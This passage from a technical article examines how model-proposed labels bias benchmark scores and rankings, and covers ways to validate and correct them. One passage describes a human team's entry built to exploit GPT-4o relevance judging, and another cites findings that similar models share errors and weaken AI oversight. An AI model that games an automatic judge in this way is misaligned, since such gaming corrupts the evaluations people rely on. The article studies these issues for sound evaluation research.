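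Wrong labels in one list raise the estimate, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows in a test of the method on links between steps of a computer-checked proof. If the builder used all 1,050 of the model's proposals instead of the 850 correct ones, the estimate would be 1,050 × 800 / 720, or about 1,167. Someone therefore has to remove the false positives first. Exact matching also raises the estimate when two annotators mark the same name with different boundaries, because their spans don't count as a match.

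The method takes little extra work when two sets of labels already exist. In *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), a keyword search flagged 49 of 2,000 markets and a search by meaning flagged 56, with 30 in common. The two searches together found 75 markets, and the estimated total is 91, with an interval of 78–104. The paper treats this as a sign that the searches miss some markets, but not as a reliable total, because both searches may miss the same ones.

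Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on recorded sessions of AI agents, where the true number of actions was known and several logs each missed some of them. With two logs that lost records in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true total in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a different kind of record, the state of the system at the end of the run, raised this to 269. In a separate simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that this record could not show. The interval then contained the true total in only 19% of trials but was barely wider than before, so the error could not be detected from the result. Theodoro also mentions an attempt to count label errors with model judges, but the intervals were too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

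### Do two models share more blind spots than a model and a person?

Results on capture-recapture suggest pairing annotators who are as different as possible. Kim and colleagues found that language models often make the same mistakes, so two of them are probably a poor pair. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

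*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge 1,000 items. The models' errors were so similar that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would have been expected if their errors were independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models forecasting events had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1–0.3 typically found among human forecasters.

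These studies concern wrong answers, not missed spans. JuICE comes closer: its six strongest models were all worst at noticing when an answer lacked necessary cultural context, finding only 19–31% of such cases. Kasner's 51% overlap also fits the idea that people and models notice different things, although people's own omissions explain part of the difference. None of these studies compares the spans that two models both miss with those that a model and a person both miss. Builders could test this by having two models and a person mark the same fully labelled documents. Until then, a model and a person who hasn't seen its labels are the safer pair, though they will still both miss some hard cases.

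### Planting known spans

A builder can also add known spans to the documents, run the whole pipeline and count how many of those spans receive a label. If 47 of 50 planted names receive one, the estimated recall is 94%. This method takes little work and is useful even for rare labels, because the builder decides how many spans to plant. The estimate is reliable only if planted spans are as hard to find as natural ones.

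Planted errors are often easier to catch than natural ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that answers questions from a database and withholds answers it scores as doubtful. When the researchers planted errors in correct answers, the system's model-based checks withheld 70–90% of the altered answers. But the system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced itself. The 70–90% figure also overstates how well the checks detect planted errors, since the system withheld at least about a third of the unchanged correct answers too.

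Models can miss planted errors. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers planted mistakes in a table of facts from published studies and asked a model to check it. The model missed all 40 cells whose contents they had swapped between rows or columns, and recognised only one of four unrelated passages as out of place.

The result therefore depends heavily on which spans the builder plants. Discarding unsuitable spans can also change the mix of types. For *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors inserted into scientific papers, one filtering step removed nearly all the errors in a study's implementation. The advertisements planted for Touché could test a labelling pipeline in the same way, but a pipeline that finds an openly promotional sentence may still miss a host's casual recommendation.

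Planted spans are best modeled on natural spans that a blind sample shows the benchmark has missed. If the benchmark missed many surnames that are also ordinary words, such as "May", the builder can plant more of those. A low score on planted spans is a clear warning, because the pipeline probably does no better on natural ones. A high score is weaker evidence, since the builder can't plant kinds of span that nobody has noticed yet.

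## How do label errors change benchmark scores and rankings?

After review, the running example has 920 labels, which cover 880 of the 1,000 true spans and include 40 wrong ones.

A perfect system would return the 1,000 true spans and nothing else. It would match 880 labels:

- Precision = 880 / 1,000 = 88.0%
- Recall = 880 / 920 = 95.7%
- F1 = 2 × 880 / (1,000 + 920) = 91.7%

The system would appear to make 160 errors, all of them actually errors in the labels. The benchmark would count 120 correct spans as false positives because the reviewers never added them, and the 40 wrong labels as spans the system missed.

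The model that proposed the labels returned 1,050 spans. These match 890 labels, including the 40 wrong ones that got past the reviewers:

- Precision = 890 / 1,050 = 84.8%
- Recall = 890 / 920 = 96.7%
- F1 = 2 × 890 / (1,050 + 920) = 90.4%

The model's true F1 is 82.9%. It made 350 errors, but the benchmark counts only 190 of them, because reviewers kept 40 of the model's wrong spans and failed to add 120 of the spans it had missed. The perfect system's score falls by about 8 points and the model's rises by about 7, so the measured gap between them is 1.3 points instead of the true 17.1.

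With less thorough reviewers, the proposing model would score higher than a perfect system. If the reviewers had added missed spans at the rate DocRED's reviewers added relations, they would have added 3 instead of 30, and the benchmark would have 893 labels. The perfect system would then score 90.1% and the proposing model 91.6%.

### Why some systems lose more than others

The table adds three invented systems. The "unrelated" systems make mistakes that have nothing to do with the proposing model's, so 88% of their correct spans are in the labels and they never repeat a wrong label. The "relative" system shares 100 of the proposing model's 150 misses and 100 of its 200 false positives.

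| System | Right | Wrong | True F1 | Labels matched | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 880 | 91.7% |
| Proposing model | 850 | 200 | 82.9% | 890 | 90.4% |
| Strong, unrelated | 950 | 50 | 95.0% | 836 | 87.1% |
| Relative of the proposing model | 850 | 200 | 82.9% | 830 | 84.3% |
| Equally good, unrelated | 850 | 200 | 82.9% | 748 | 75.9% |

Among the last three systems in the table, the relative and the unrelated system below it are equally good, but the relative scores 8.3 points higher because it shares an origin with the proposing model. The strong unrelated system finds 100 more true spans than the proposing model and produces a quarter as many false positives, but still ranks below that model.

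The label errors do much less harm to comparisons between unrelated systems. If a system returns about 1,000 spans, its measured F1 is roughly 0.917 times its true F1. Two unrelated systems with true scores of 95% and 90% would get about 87.1% and 82.5%, so the gap shrinks only from 5 points to 4.6. Most of the compression in the running example therefore comes from the advantage the labels give the proposing model, rather than from the lower maximum score.

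The ceiling of 91.7% also applies only to systems that don't repeat the labels' mistakes. A system that returned exactly the 920 labels would score 100%, although its true F1 would be 91.7%. A system that scores above the ceiling has copied some wrong labels or missed some of the same spans as the reviewers. Readers of a real benchmark usually can't tell when this happens, because nobody has measured the ceiling.

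### The same search systems under human and model labels

The best evidence on rankings comes from search engines, because researchers have scored the same systems with labels from people, from models and from both. These labels are grades for how relevant a document is to a query, not spans, but for both kinds of label the question is whether cheaper ones put systems in the same order.

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of labelling documents for a TREC competition with 77 entries from 19 teams. Trained assessors graded documents for 27 queries without help. For 29 other queries, they saw only the documents that OpenAI's GPT-4o had not judged irrelevant. For another 30, they also saw GPT-4o's grades and could change them. GPT-4o alone graded documents for all 301 queries, using a tool called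 UMBRELA.

The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare how two sets of labels ranked the entries. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For the 27 queries, tau between the rankings from the assessors' labels and from GPT-4o's was 0.89 on a score that rewards relevant documents near the top of the list, so about one pair of entries in 18 was in the opposite order. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o's labels can replace human ones for ranking whole systems, and that adding people to the process brought no obvious benefit.

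The evidence for replacing human labels is stronger than the evidence that human review adds nothing. Each form of review covered different queries, so a comparison between assisted and unassisted rankings mixes the effects of the labels and the queries. No second person graded the same documents, so the normal disagreement between people is unknown. Assessors may also have anchored on GPT-4o's output. Within single queries, tau between its ranking and theirs averaged 0.55 when they worked unaided, 0.62 when they saw its shortlist and 0.72 when they also saw its grades.

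GPT-4o tended to grade documents higher than the assessors did. It graded 384 documents "perfectly relevant" that they graded only "highly relevant", while both gave the top grade to 263. Higher grades don't change the ranking of systems if every system benefits equally. But *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Mackenzie, 2026) found that models systematically overrate documents, and that their grades can depend heavily on a passage's length and wording. A search system that favours the kinds of passages models overrate could gain an unfair advantage.

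### What happens near the top

*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) objects that a high overall tau comes largely from easy comparisons between strong and weak systems, while researchers usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones. The table shows what Clarke and Dietz found when they compared only the entries that did best under human labels. They also simulated a competition in which every team used UMBRELA's grades to reorder its results before submitting them.

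| Entries compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.89 | 6% |
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 8% |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 24% |
| Top 60, all reordered by UMBRELA | 0.63 | 18% |
| Top 20, all reordered by UMBRELA | 0.44 | 28% |
| Top 5, all reordered by UMBRELA | −0.40 | 70% |

In the simulation, twelve systems scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 under the assessors' labels. Reordering results by UMBRELA's grades did improve the systems by the assessors' standards, so a team would have good reason to do it, but it also meant that UMBRELA was no longer an independent measure. This is the most extreme case, because the same grades both ordered the results and scored them.

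Clarke's team submitted an entry designed to exploit automatic scoring. They had GPT-4o judge documents gathered from 15 preliminary searches, then ranked the documents by its verdicts. The entry came fifth under GPT-4o's labels and 28th under human ones. Ian Soboroff's *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) had already explained the underlying problem. Deciding whether a document is relevant is the same task as searching, so a model that supplies the labels is also, in effect, a competitor.

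The drop among the top 20 is less conclusive than the simulation because strong systems differ little, only 27 queries had human labels, and a second group of assessors might also have reordered the top of the list. *NormasTCU* (2026), which introduces a Brazilian test collection, also points to variation between annotators. It suggests that a model's labels may be a stable basis for ranking systems when only one annotator is available, but only with scores that account for each document's rank. It found the model's labels inadequate for counting relevant documents in the top ten.

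### Later ranking studies

*Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2024) examined five years of another TREC competition and reached a similar conclusion about the top entries. Tau was between 0.80 and 0.90 on a measure like the one above, but some entries moved more than 40 places. Among pairs of systems that didn't differ significantly under human labels, GPT-4's labels showed a statistically significant difference in 36% to 67% of cases, even when both sets of labels covered the same number of queries. The two sets covered different queries, however, which probably explains some of these disagreements.

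*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) tested whether a language model's labels favour related systems. It compared rankings by language models with an ideal ranking, made by sorting documents according to their human labels. On one collection, the ideal ranking scored 0.892 under human labels, and the best model-based ranking, by Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 0.747. When Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the labels, Gemini 1.5 Flash's ranking scored higher than the ideal ranking, 0.947 to 0.864.

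The comparison probably overstates how much the judge favours models. The ideal ranking came from the same human labels that scored it, so any mistakes in those labels counted in its favour. But the reversal is large, and the researchers ruled out one explanation, that the judge prefers text written by a model, because its scores hardly changed when they had Gemini rewrite the documents.

*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) used eight ranking models from three families both to order search results and to label them. Each model tended to give the best scores to its own rankings and those of other models in its family. With labels from the smaller RankLLaMA model, that model came first and the larger RankLLaMA second, and with labels from the larger one, the order reversed.

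Rank1, one of the families, may also have lost credit for relevant documents that human assessors had not graded. They had graded only 71% to 88% of the documents in its top ten, compared with at least 96% for RankLLaMA.

In some newer comparisons, model labels have ranked systems much as human labels do, particularly when the systems differ a lot. On two collections in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, the Spearman correlation with human rankings was at least 0.91 on the main score. On COVID-19 research, where the human assessors were specialists, it was between 0.64 and 0.82. Spearman correlations compare systems' positions instead of pairs of systems and are usually higher than tau. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026), about tools that help readers judge whether news is trustworthy, gives a tau of 0.872 for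 ranking the tools' reports and 0.678 for ranking the questions they suggest.

In the 2025 TREC competition, assessors and a group of models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba labelled documents for the same 22 queries (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). The same two entries came first and second under both sets of labels. The fourth-placed entry under the human labels fell to eighth under the models' labels, but the entries from fourth to ninth were within 0.013 of each other, so small changes could easily reorder them.

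Teams in that competition could also submit their own relevance labels. The best submissions matched the assessors' five-point grades only 30% to 34% of the time. Rankings can stay similar despite frequent disagreement over individual labels, because each system's score averages many labels and errors unrelated to the systems partly cancel out. Adding more labels doesn't remove errors that consistently help one system.

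### Audits of published benchmarks

Errors in human labels can distort rankings too. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in 2021 that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average across the test sets of ten widely used datasets, including ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Larger image models did better on the original labels, but smaller ones could do better on the mislabelled items once the labels were corrected. The larger models had probably learned some of the systematic labelling mistakes in the training data.

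More recent audits have found much higher error rates on harder tasks. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) examined benchmarks in which a system turns a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A generated query counts as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query written by a person. An AI agent flagged suspicious items, and SQL experts made the final decisions. This review found errors in 52.8% of 498 items from BIRD and 62.8% of 121 items from Spider 2.0-Snow. In one BIRD question about grades 1 to 12, the reference query also counted children in kindergarten.

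BIRD's builders used independent annotators followed by expert review, so its problems didn't come from simply accepting a model's suggestions. The audit of FOLIO and MALLS described earlier also found errors in about 42% of the items from each dataset.

Jin and Zhu then corrected 48 of 100 randomly chosen BIRD questions and retested 16 systems. Twelve systems improved and four got worse. The table shows some of the largest changes in rank.

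| System | Place before correction | Place after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81% after the corrections, and 26 of its answers changed from wrong to right. For 14 of these, the experts had changed the question or its background information as well as the reference query, and for the other 12 they had corrected only the reference query. In five of those 12, the annotators had forgotten to remove duplicates before counting. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, had made the same mistake on two of these five questions and lost credit for both when the experts corrected the labels. Errors in human labels can therefore also raise the score of a system that makes the same errors.

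The ranking of systems before correction had a Spearman correlation of only 0.32 with the ranking afterwards. Wrong reference queries explain only part of this change, because the experts also rewrote 19 unclear questions and corrected the background information for 17. When they changed only the queries, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the fully corrected one. The experts revised each item for up to three rounds to reach agreement with their AI agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, so the corrected labels may favour systems that interpret questions as o3 does.

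Auditors can also favour a system through their choice of items to check. For *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, researchers looked for label errors in questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on. This finds bad labels efficiently, but correcting those items can only raise that system's score on them or leave it the same. The researchers acknowledge that the overall error rate is unknown, and they left about 95 disputed items unchanged because they couldn't prove the answer key wrong.

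There is less evidence about how label errors affect rankings on benchmarks that test information extraction from text. *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes* (Goh and Mueller, 2025) describes wrong and inconsistent labels in public datasets of financial entities, lease terms and personal data, but it doesn't report error rates or compare rankings before and after correction. Goh and Mueller work for Cleanlab, which sells tools for finding such errors.

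Five models from OpenAI and Google got between 96.6% and 97.9% of individual fields right on Goh and Mueller's corrected test for personal data. Because these scores are within 1.3 points of each other, even 1% of wrong labels could change the models' order if those labels favoured some models over others. Goh and Mueller also used leading AI models to check the new labels but don't name them, so it is unclear whether any of the five helped to correct the test on which they were scored.

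### When label errors matter

Label errors usually don't reverse large differences between systems. For *KnowVis* (2026), which tests image generators' knowledge of the world, researchers corrected an automatic judge's mistakes on 50 images from five generators. The top generator stayed first, and two neighbouring generators swapped places. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports a similar pattern for errors in scoring software rather than labels. Those errors didn't change which generation of models was stronger, but they did affect finer comparisons, such as those between different setups of a model.

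Label errors matter more when they are concentrated in hard cases, because strong systems often differ only on those cases. Suppose system A finds 980 of the 1,000 true spans, and system B finds the same spans except for 30 difficult ones, for a total of 950. Neither system marks any false spans, and neither is related to the proposing model. The benchmark still has 880 correct labels and 40 wrong ones, and lacks 120 true spans.

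| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True F1 | 99.0% | 97.4% |
| Measured F1 if the 120 missing labels are random | 90.8% | 89.4% |
| Measured F1 if they include all 30 difficult spans and the other 90 are random | 90.7% | 92.2% |

If the labels omit spans at random, both scores fall by about 8 points and A stays ahead. If the reviewers also missed the 30 difficult spans, each extra span A finds counts as a false positive, and B scores higher. The benchmark's precision and recall are the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from them which ranking to expect.

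## How should the labels be validated and the scores corrected?

Two sets of labels with the same precision and recall can rank two systems in opposite orders, as they did with systems A and B. To find out which order is right, a builder needs some labels that the proposing model didn't influence. A random sample of documents that people label blind is enough to measure the errors in the other labels, and often to correct the scores.

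### A validation protocol

1. Fix the guidelines and the prompt on development documents, and keep those documents out of every later step, since tuning on them makes the labels look better than they are.
2. Draw a random sample of test documents and have people label it blind, ideally two people who settle their differences afterwards.
3. Compare the finished labels with the blind ones, and report precision and recall for each category. An overall recall of 88% could combine 92% on 900 company names with 52% on 100 product names.
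4. Keep a log of every proposal and what the reviewers did with it, including the spans they added.
5. Record the exact model version, prompt and settings, including the ones that the builder tried and dropped.
6. Score every system on the sample twice, once with the assisted labels and once with the blind ones. A system whose score falls sharply on the blind labels was probably benefiting from the proposing model's mistakes.
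7. Report the proposing model's own score outside the ranking, and mark any systems related to it.

*Large Language Model Hacking* provides the best evidence for the fifth step. It repeated 37 social science labelling tasks with 18 models and several versions of each prompt, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. The conclusions differed from those based on human labels about 31% of the time for the best models and 50% for the smallest.

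A researcher could have found a statistically significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none, by choosing a convenient model and prompt. The figure was still 69.7% with only the seven best models to choose from. Many of these results were close to the threshold for significance, where errors were most common, and newer models would probably do better. But a benchmark builder who tries ten prompts and publishes the labels from one can choose a convenient result in the same way. The researchers recommend registering the choice of models and prompts in advance and reporting every combination tested.

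### Blind comparison

If human and model labels differ and nobody knows which are better, a builder can show both to an expert without saying which is which. Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) used this method in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*. The labels marked habits of biased thinking, such as concluding from one failed interview that one will never get a job, in questions that people had sent to therapists. Two earlier annotators had agreed on only 33.7% of the questions they both labelled. GPT-4 labelled each question five times, and the researchers kept the labels that appeared in at least four runs.

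They then randomly picked 101 texts on which the human and GPT-4 labels differed. Three psychology experts saw the two labels in random order and could choose either one, both, or neither, or mark one as partly right. All three split their choices almost evenly between the human and GPT-4 labels. One expert rejected both labels in 45% of cases, while the others did so in 5% and 9%. Agreement among the three was low, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.20.

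Sharma and colleagues reasonably call the result inconclusive. Many of the texts described events rather than thoughts, so they may have had no single right label. GPT-4's five runs agreed much better with each other (kappa 0.78), but a model can make the same mistake in every run. A classifier trained on GPT-4's labels also scored higher than one trained on the human labels. Since each was tested on labels from its own source, this shows that GPT-4's labels are easier to predict, not that they are correct.

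With 101 cases, an even split is compatible with a true preference of up to about 60% for either side. Detecting a 60–40 preference reliably would take about 200 cases. Blind comparison also covers only the cases where the labels differ, so it can't reveal a span that both sides missed. Judges of span labels should therefore see the whole text and be able to mark spans that neither side found.

### The alternative annotator test

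Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a way to decide whether a model is as good a choice as one more human annotator. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 random items, and the model labels them too. The test has four steps:

1. Leave out one annotator, say Cara.
2. For each item, count how many of the other annotators agree with the model and how many agree with Cara. Whichever has more agreement wins the item, and a draw counts for both.
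3. Compare the share of items that the model wins or draws with Cara's share. The model beats Cara if its share is significantly higher than hers minus an allowance for the money and time it saves. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

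Suppose the model wins or draws 88 of 100 items and Cara 90. With an allowance of 0.15, the model counts as beating Cara even though she did slightly better. When Calderon and colleagues tried different allowances on ten datasets, nearly all models passed above 0.3 and nearly all failed below 0.05, so a builder should choose the allowance before seeing the results.

Passing a test that only compares the model with the available annotators doesn't show that the model's labels are true. Weak annotators make the test easier to pass, and annotators who have seen the model's suggestions will agree with it more often.

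The test can also give misleading results when one label is much more common than the others. On one dataset of summary ratings, the small model Mistral did best on the test's measure, although its ratings correlated with the human ones at only 0.12. People had given the top mark for consistency 89% of the time, and Mistral gave it about as often. In Auto-Features, a model that always answered "none" would be right on about 92% of the questions. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

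Some evidence supports using the later version of the test by Omar and colleagues for tasks on which people agree. On a set of photographs with known correct labels, the test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. In simulations, a model that answered at random started to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

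Both tests need a list of items, so they work better for linking spans to a catalogue than for finding spans. For finding spans, a builder could treat each document as an item and compare the marked spans by F1, since the original test allows any measure of similarity. However, spans that everyone missed would still not affect the result.

### Validation without human labels

*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a US Federal Reserve staff paper, proposes a check for cases where reliable human labels don't exist. A model labels a passage, for example as negative, and then writes new passages to fit that label. If the new passages are similar enough in meaning to the original, the label counts as valid. Before the check can be used, the model must give its own passages the label it wrote them for at least 90% of the time, and passages written for different labels must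 be clearly distinguishable.

Hansen tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on sentences from financial news that people had labelled positive, neutral or negative. In one sample, all the human annotators had agreed on the label of every sentence. Hansen excluded the sentences that failed the two conditions, which left 84.

| Claude's label | Sentences | Passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the annotators' | 77 | 64 (83%) |
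| Different from the annotators' | 7 | 5 (71%) |

The check therefore accepted labels that contradicted unanimous annotators almost as often as labels that matched them, although seven is a small number. Hansen argues that the annotators may have been wrong in some of these cases. For example, they had called a sentence about €30 million in restructuring costs neutral, and Claude had called it negative. That is plausible, but the check can't settle the question because it mainly measures whether the model uses a label consistently. It also applies to labels for whole passages and has no obvious way to find a missed span. It may help identify badly defined labels, such as the five-point sentiment scale on which Claude often failed the first condition, but it doesn't replace a blind sample.

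### Correcting an average

A builder who knows how wrong the model's labels are can correct for it. Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, does this for averages and some other statistics. Suppose a system's accuracy is 0.90 on 5,000 items when a model supplies the labels. On a random sample of 200 of those items, its accuracy is 0.80 by blind human labels and 0.88 by the model's labels. The model's labels are 0.08 too generous on the sample, so:

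corrected score = model score on all items + (human score on sample − model score on sample)

= 0.90 + (0.80 − 0.88) = 0.82

The human labels alone would give a score of 0.80. The corrected score is a little higher because the sample was slightly harder than the full set, judging by the model's labels.

The benefit of the model's labels depends on how often they disagree with the human labels. The table shows three possible outcomes for the sample of 200. With human labels alone, the 95% margin of error would be about 5.5 points either way.

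| Items on which human and model labels disagree | Margin after correction | Human labels that would give the same margin |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 3 points | about 700 |
| 24 | 4.7 points | about 270 |
| 44 | 6.5 points | about 150 |

In the last row, the model's labels make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the model's labels a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how useful they are:

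corrected score = human score on sample + weight × (model score on all items − model score on sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the model.

The method assumes that the sample is random, that the human labels are right and that the model had no access to the sample. Inaccurate model labels make the result less precise but don't bias it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that intervals are too narrow if the same data both trained the model and corrected its labels. Tuning a prompt on the blind sample could cause the same problem.

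### Correcting for known error rates

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published another correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for scores that a model assigns. It needs the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of right items that the judge accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong items that it rejects. The observed rate combines right items that the judge accepted with wrong ones that it let through:

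observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula also works for human reviewers. In the running example, they accepted 84.8% of the proposals, including every correct one, and rejected 80% of the wrong ones. The true precision of the proposals is therefore (0.848 + 0.8 − 1) / (1 + 0.8 − 1) = 81.0%. If the builder had estimated the 80% from 50 planted errors, the interval around it would be 67% to 89%, and the corrected precision would range from about 77% to 83%.

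The correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance grows with the inverse square of the denominator, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. If both are 60%, the denominator is 0.2, and a 2-point error in the observed rate becomes a 10-point error in the corrected one.

The same paper warns against correcting several systems with one set of error rates. Suppose two systems are both right 80% of the time, and one of them is related to the model judge. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers from either system, but it accepts 50% of the related system's wrong answers and only 30% of the unrelated system's. It therefore accepts 82% of the related system's answers and 78% of the unrelated system's. If the builder corrects both scores with the unrelated system's error rates, the related system gets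 86.7% and the unrelated system gets 80%, although they are equally accurate. The builder therefore has to measure the judge's error rates separately for each system, or at least for each family of systems.

### Correcting F1

F1 needs more than a correction to an average because it is a ratio of totals. Averaging the F1 of each document gives a different number, since a document with one span then counts as much as a document with ten. A builder can correct the totals first and calculate F1 from them:

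F1 = 2 × matches / (spans the system returned + true spans)

The builder already knows how many spans the system returned, so only the counts of matches and true spans need correcting. Suppose people label 100 of the running example's 500 documents blind, they make no mistakes, and the sample is perfectly typical. They find 200 true spans in the sample, 16 more than the 184 in the assisted labels. Each sampled document stands for five, so the estimated total is the 920 spans in the assisted labels plus 5 × 16, which is 1,000. The table corrects the match counts of two systems from the previous section in the same way.

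| | Proposing model | Strong, unrelated system |
|---|---|---|
| Spans returned | 1,050 | 1,000 |
| Matches with assisted labels, all documents | 890 | 836 |
| Matches with assisted labels, sample | 178 | 167 |
| Matches with blind labels, sample | 170 | 190 |
| Corrected matches | 890 − 5 × 8 = 850 | 836 + 5 × 23 = 951 |
| F1 before correction | 90.4% | 87.1% |
| F1 after correction | 82.9% | 95.1% |

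The correction reverses the order of the two systems and brings both within 0.1 points of their true scores. A real sample would be less typical, and each corrected score would be uncertain by roughly three points either way. That is precise enough to separate these two systems but not two whose scores differ by a point. The builder can estimate the uncertainty by recalculating the scores on many random redraws of the sampled documents.

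### A correction used on a whole dataset

*NaiAD* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used a form of prediction-powered inference on 58,999 texts that contain advertisements, nearly all of them answers written by a language model. A model rated each text from 1 to 5 for relevance, coherence, effectiveness as an advertisement and how likely a reader was to click. People also rated 684 of the texts, about 1.2%, and the team used the differences between the human and model ratings to adjust the model's other ratings. It corrected relevance and coherence with a smooth curve. For the two commercial ratings it used decision trees, which can represent sudden jumps, because readers tend either to be persuaded or not.

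These corrections pushed the ratings towards the middle, so the team stretched them until their average and spread matched those of the human ratings. This makes the distribution realistic, but it doesn't show that the right texts have the high ratings. If the model had confused a good advertisement with a bad one, both could keep the wrong rating and the distribution would still match. Zhang and colleagues call the other 99% of the dataset "rigorously human-aligned", which is too strong because prediction-powered inference guarantees its result for averages over many items, not for individual labels.

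The team corrected the ratings but not the positions of the advertisements. Correcting a benchmark's scores also leaves its labels unchanged, so the builder has to publish the blind sample and the correction method with the labels.

### How many blind labels to buy

The table shows how much work a blind sample takes in the running example if two people label each document and resolve their disagreements. The estimates are based on 5 minutes of work per document for short texts and 30 minutes for difficult ones, about as long as DocRED took. The last column shows the 95% interval if the assisted labels contain 88% of the spans in the sample.

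| Documents labelled blind | True spans | Hours, short texts | Hours, difficult texts | Interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 4 | 25 | 80–93% |
| 100 | 200 | 8 | 50 | 83–92% |
| 200 | 400 | 17 | 100 | 84–91% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 42 | 250 | No sampling error |

The first 50 documents are the most useful, because they would reveal an unsuspected recall of 60%. After that, halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many documents. Rare categories need far more. For example, if a sample of 200 documents contains only 20 product names and the assisted labels include 18 of them, the confidence interval for recall is 70–97%.

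Human labels alone can work better than a larger set of corrected model labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, 100 human labels led to false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30–38% for a mix of human and uncorrected model labels. Two corrections related to prediction-powered inference greatly reduced the false positives, but they increased the share of real differences that went undetected by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, about 20% of conclusions were wrong, which was lower on average than with any method that used model labels. These tests compared groups of texts, so the figures may not apply to comparisons of systems, but they suggest paying for human labels before trying elaborate corrections.

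For a test set the size of the running example, with short texts, labelling everything blind takes about a working week. This is better if the builder expects the leading systems to differ by only a few points, wants a score for every category, or plans to rank systems related to the model that proposed the labels. That model's labels can still go into the training data, where errors do less harm. Labelling a blind sample and correcting the scores makes more sense when the test set has many thousands of items or each document takes an expert half an hour.

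Annotators who label the whole test set blind can still look through the model's spans afterwards. The log should record which labels they add at that stage, because those labels slightly favour the model.
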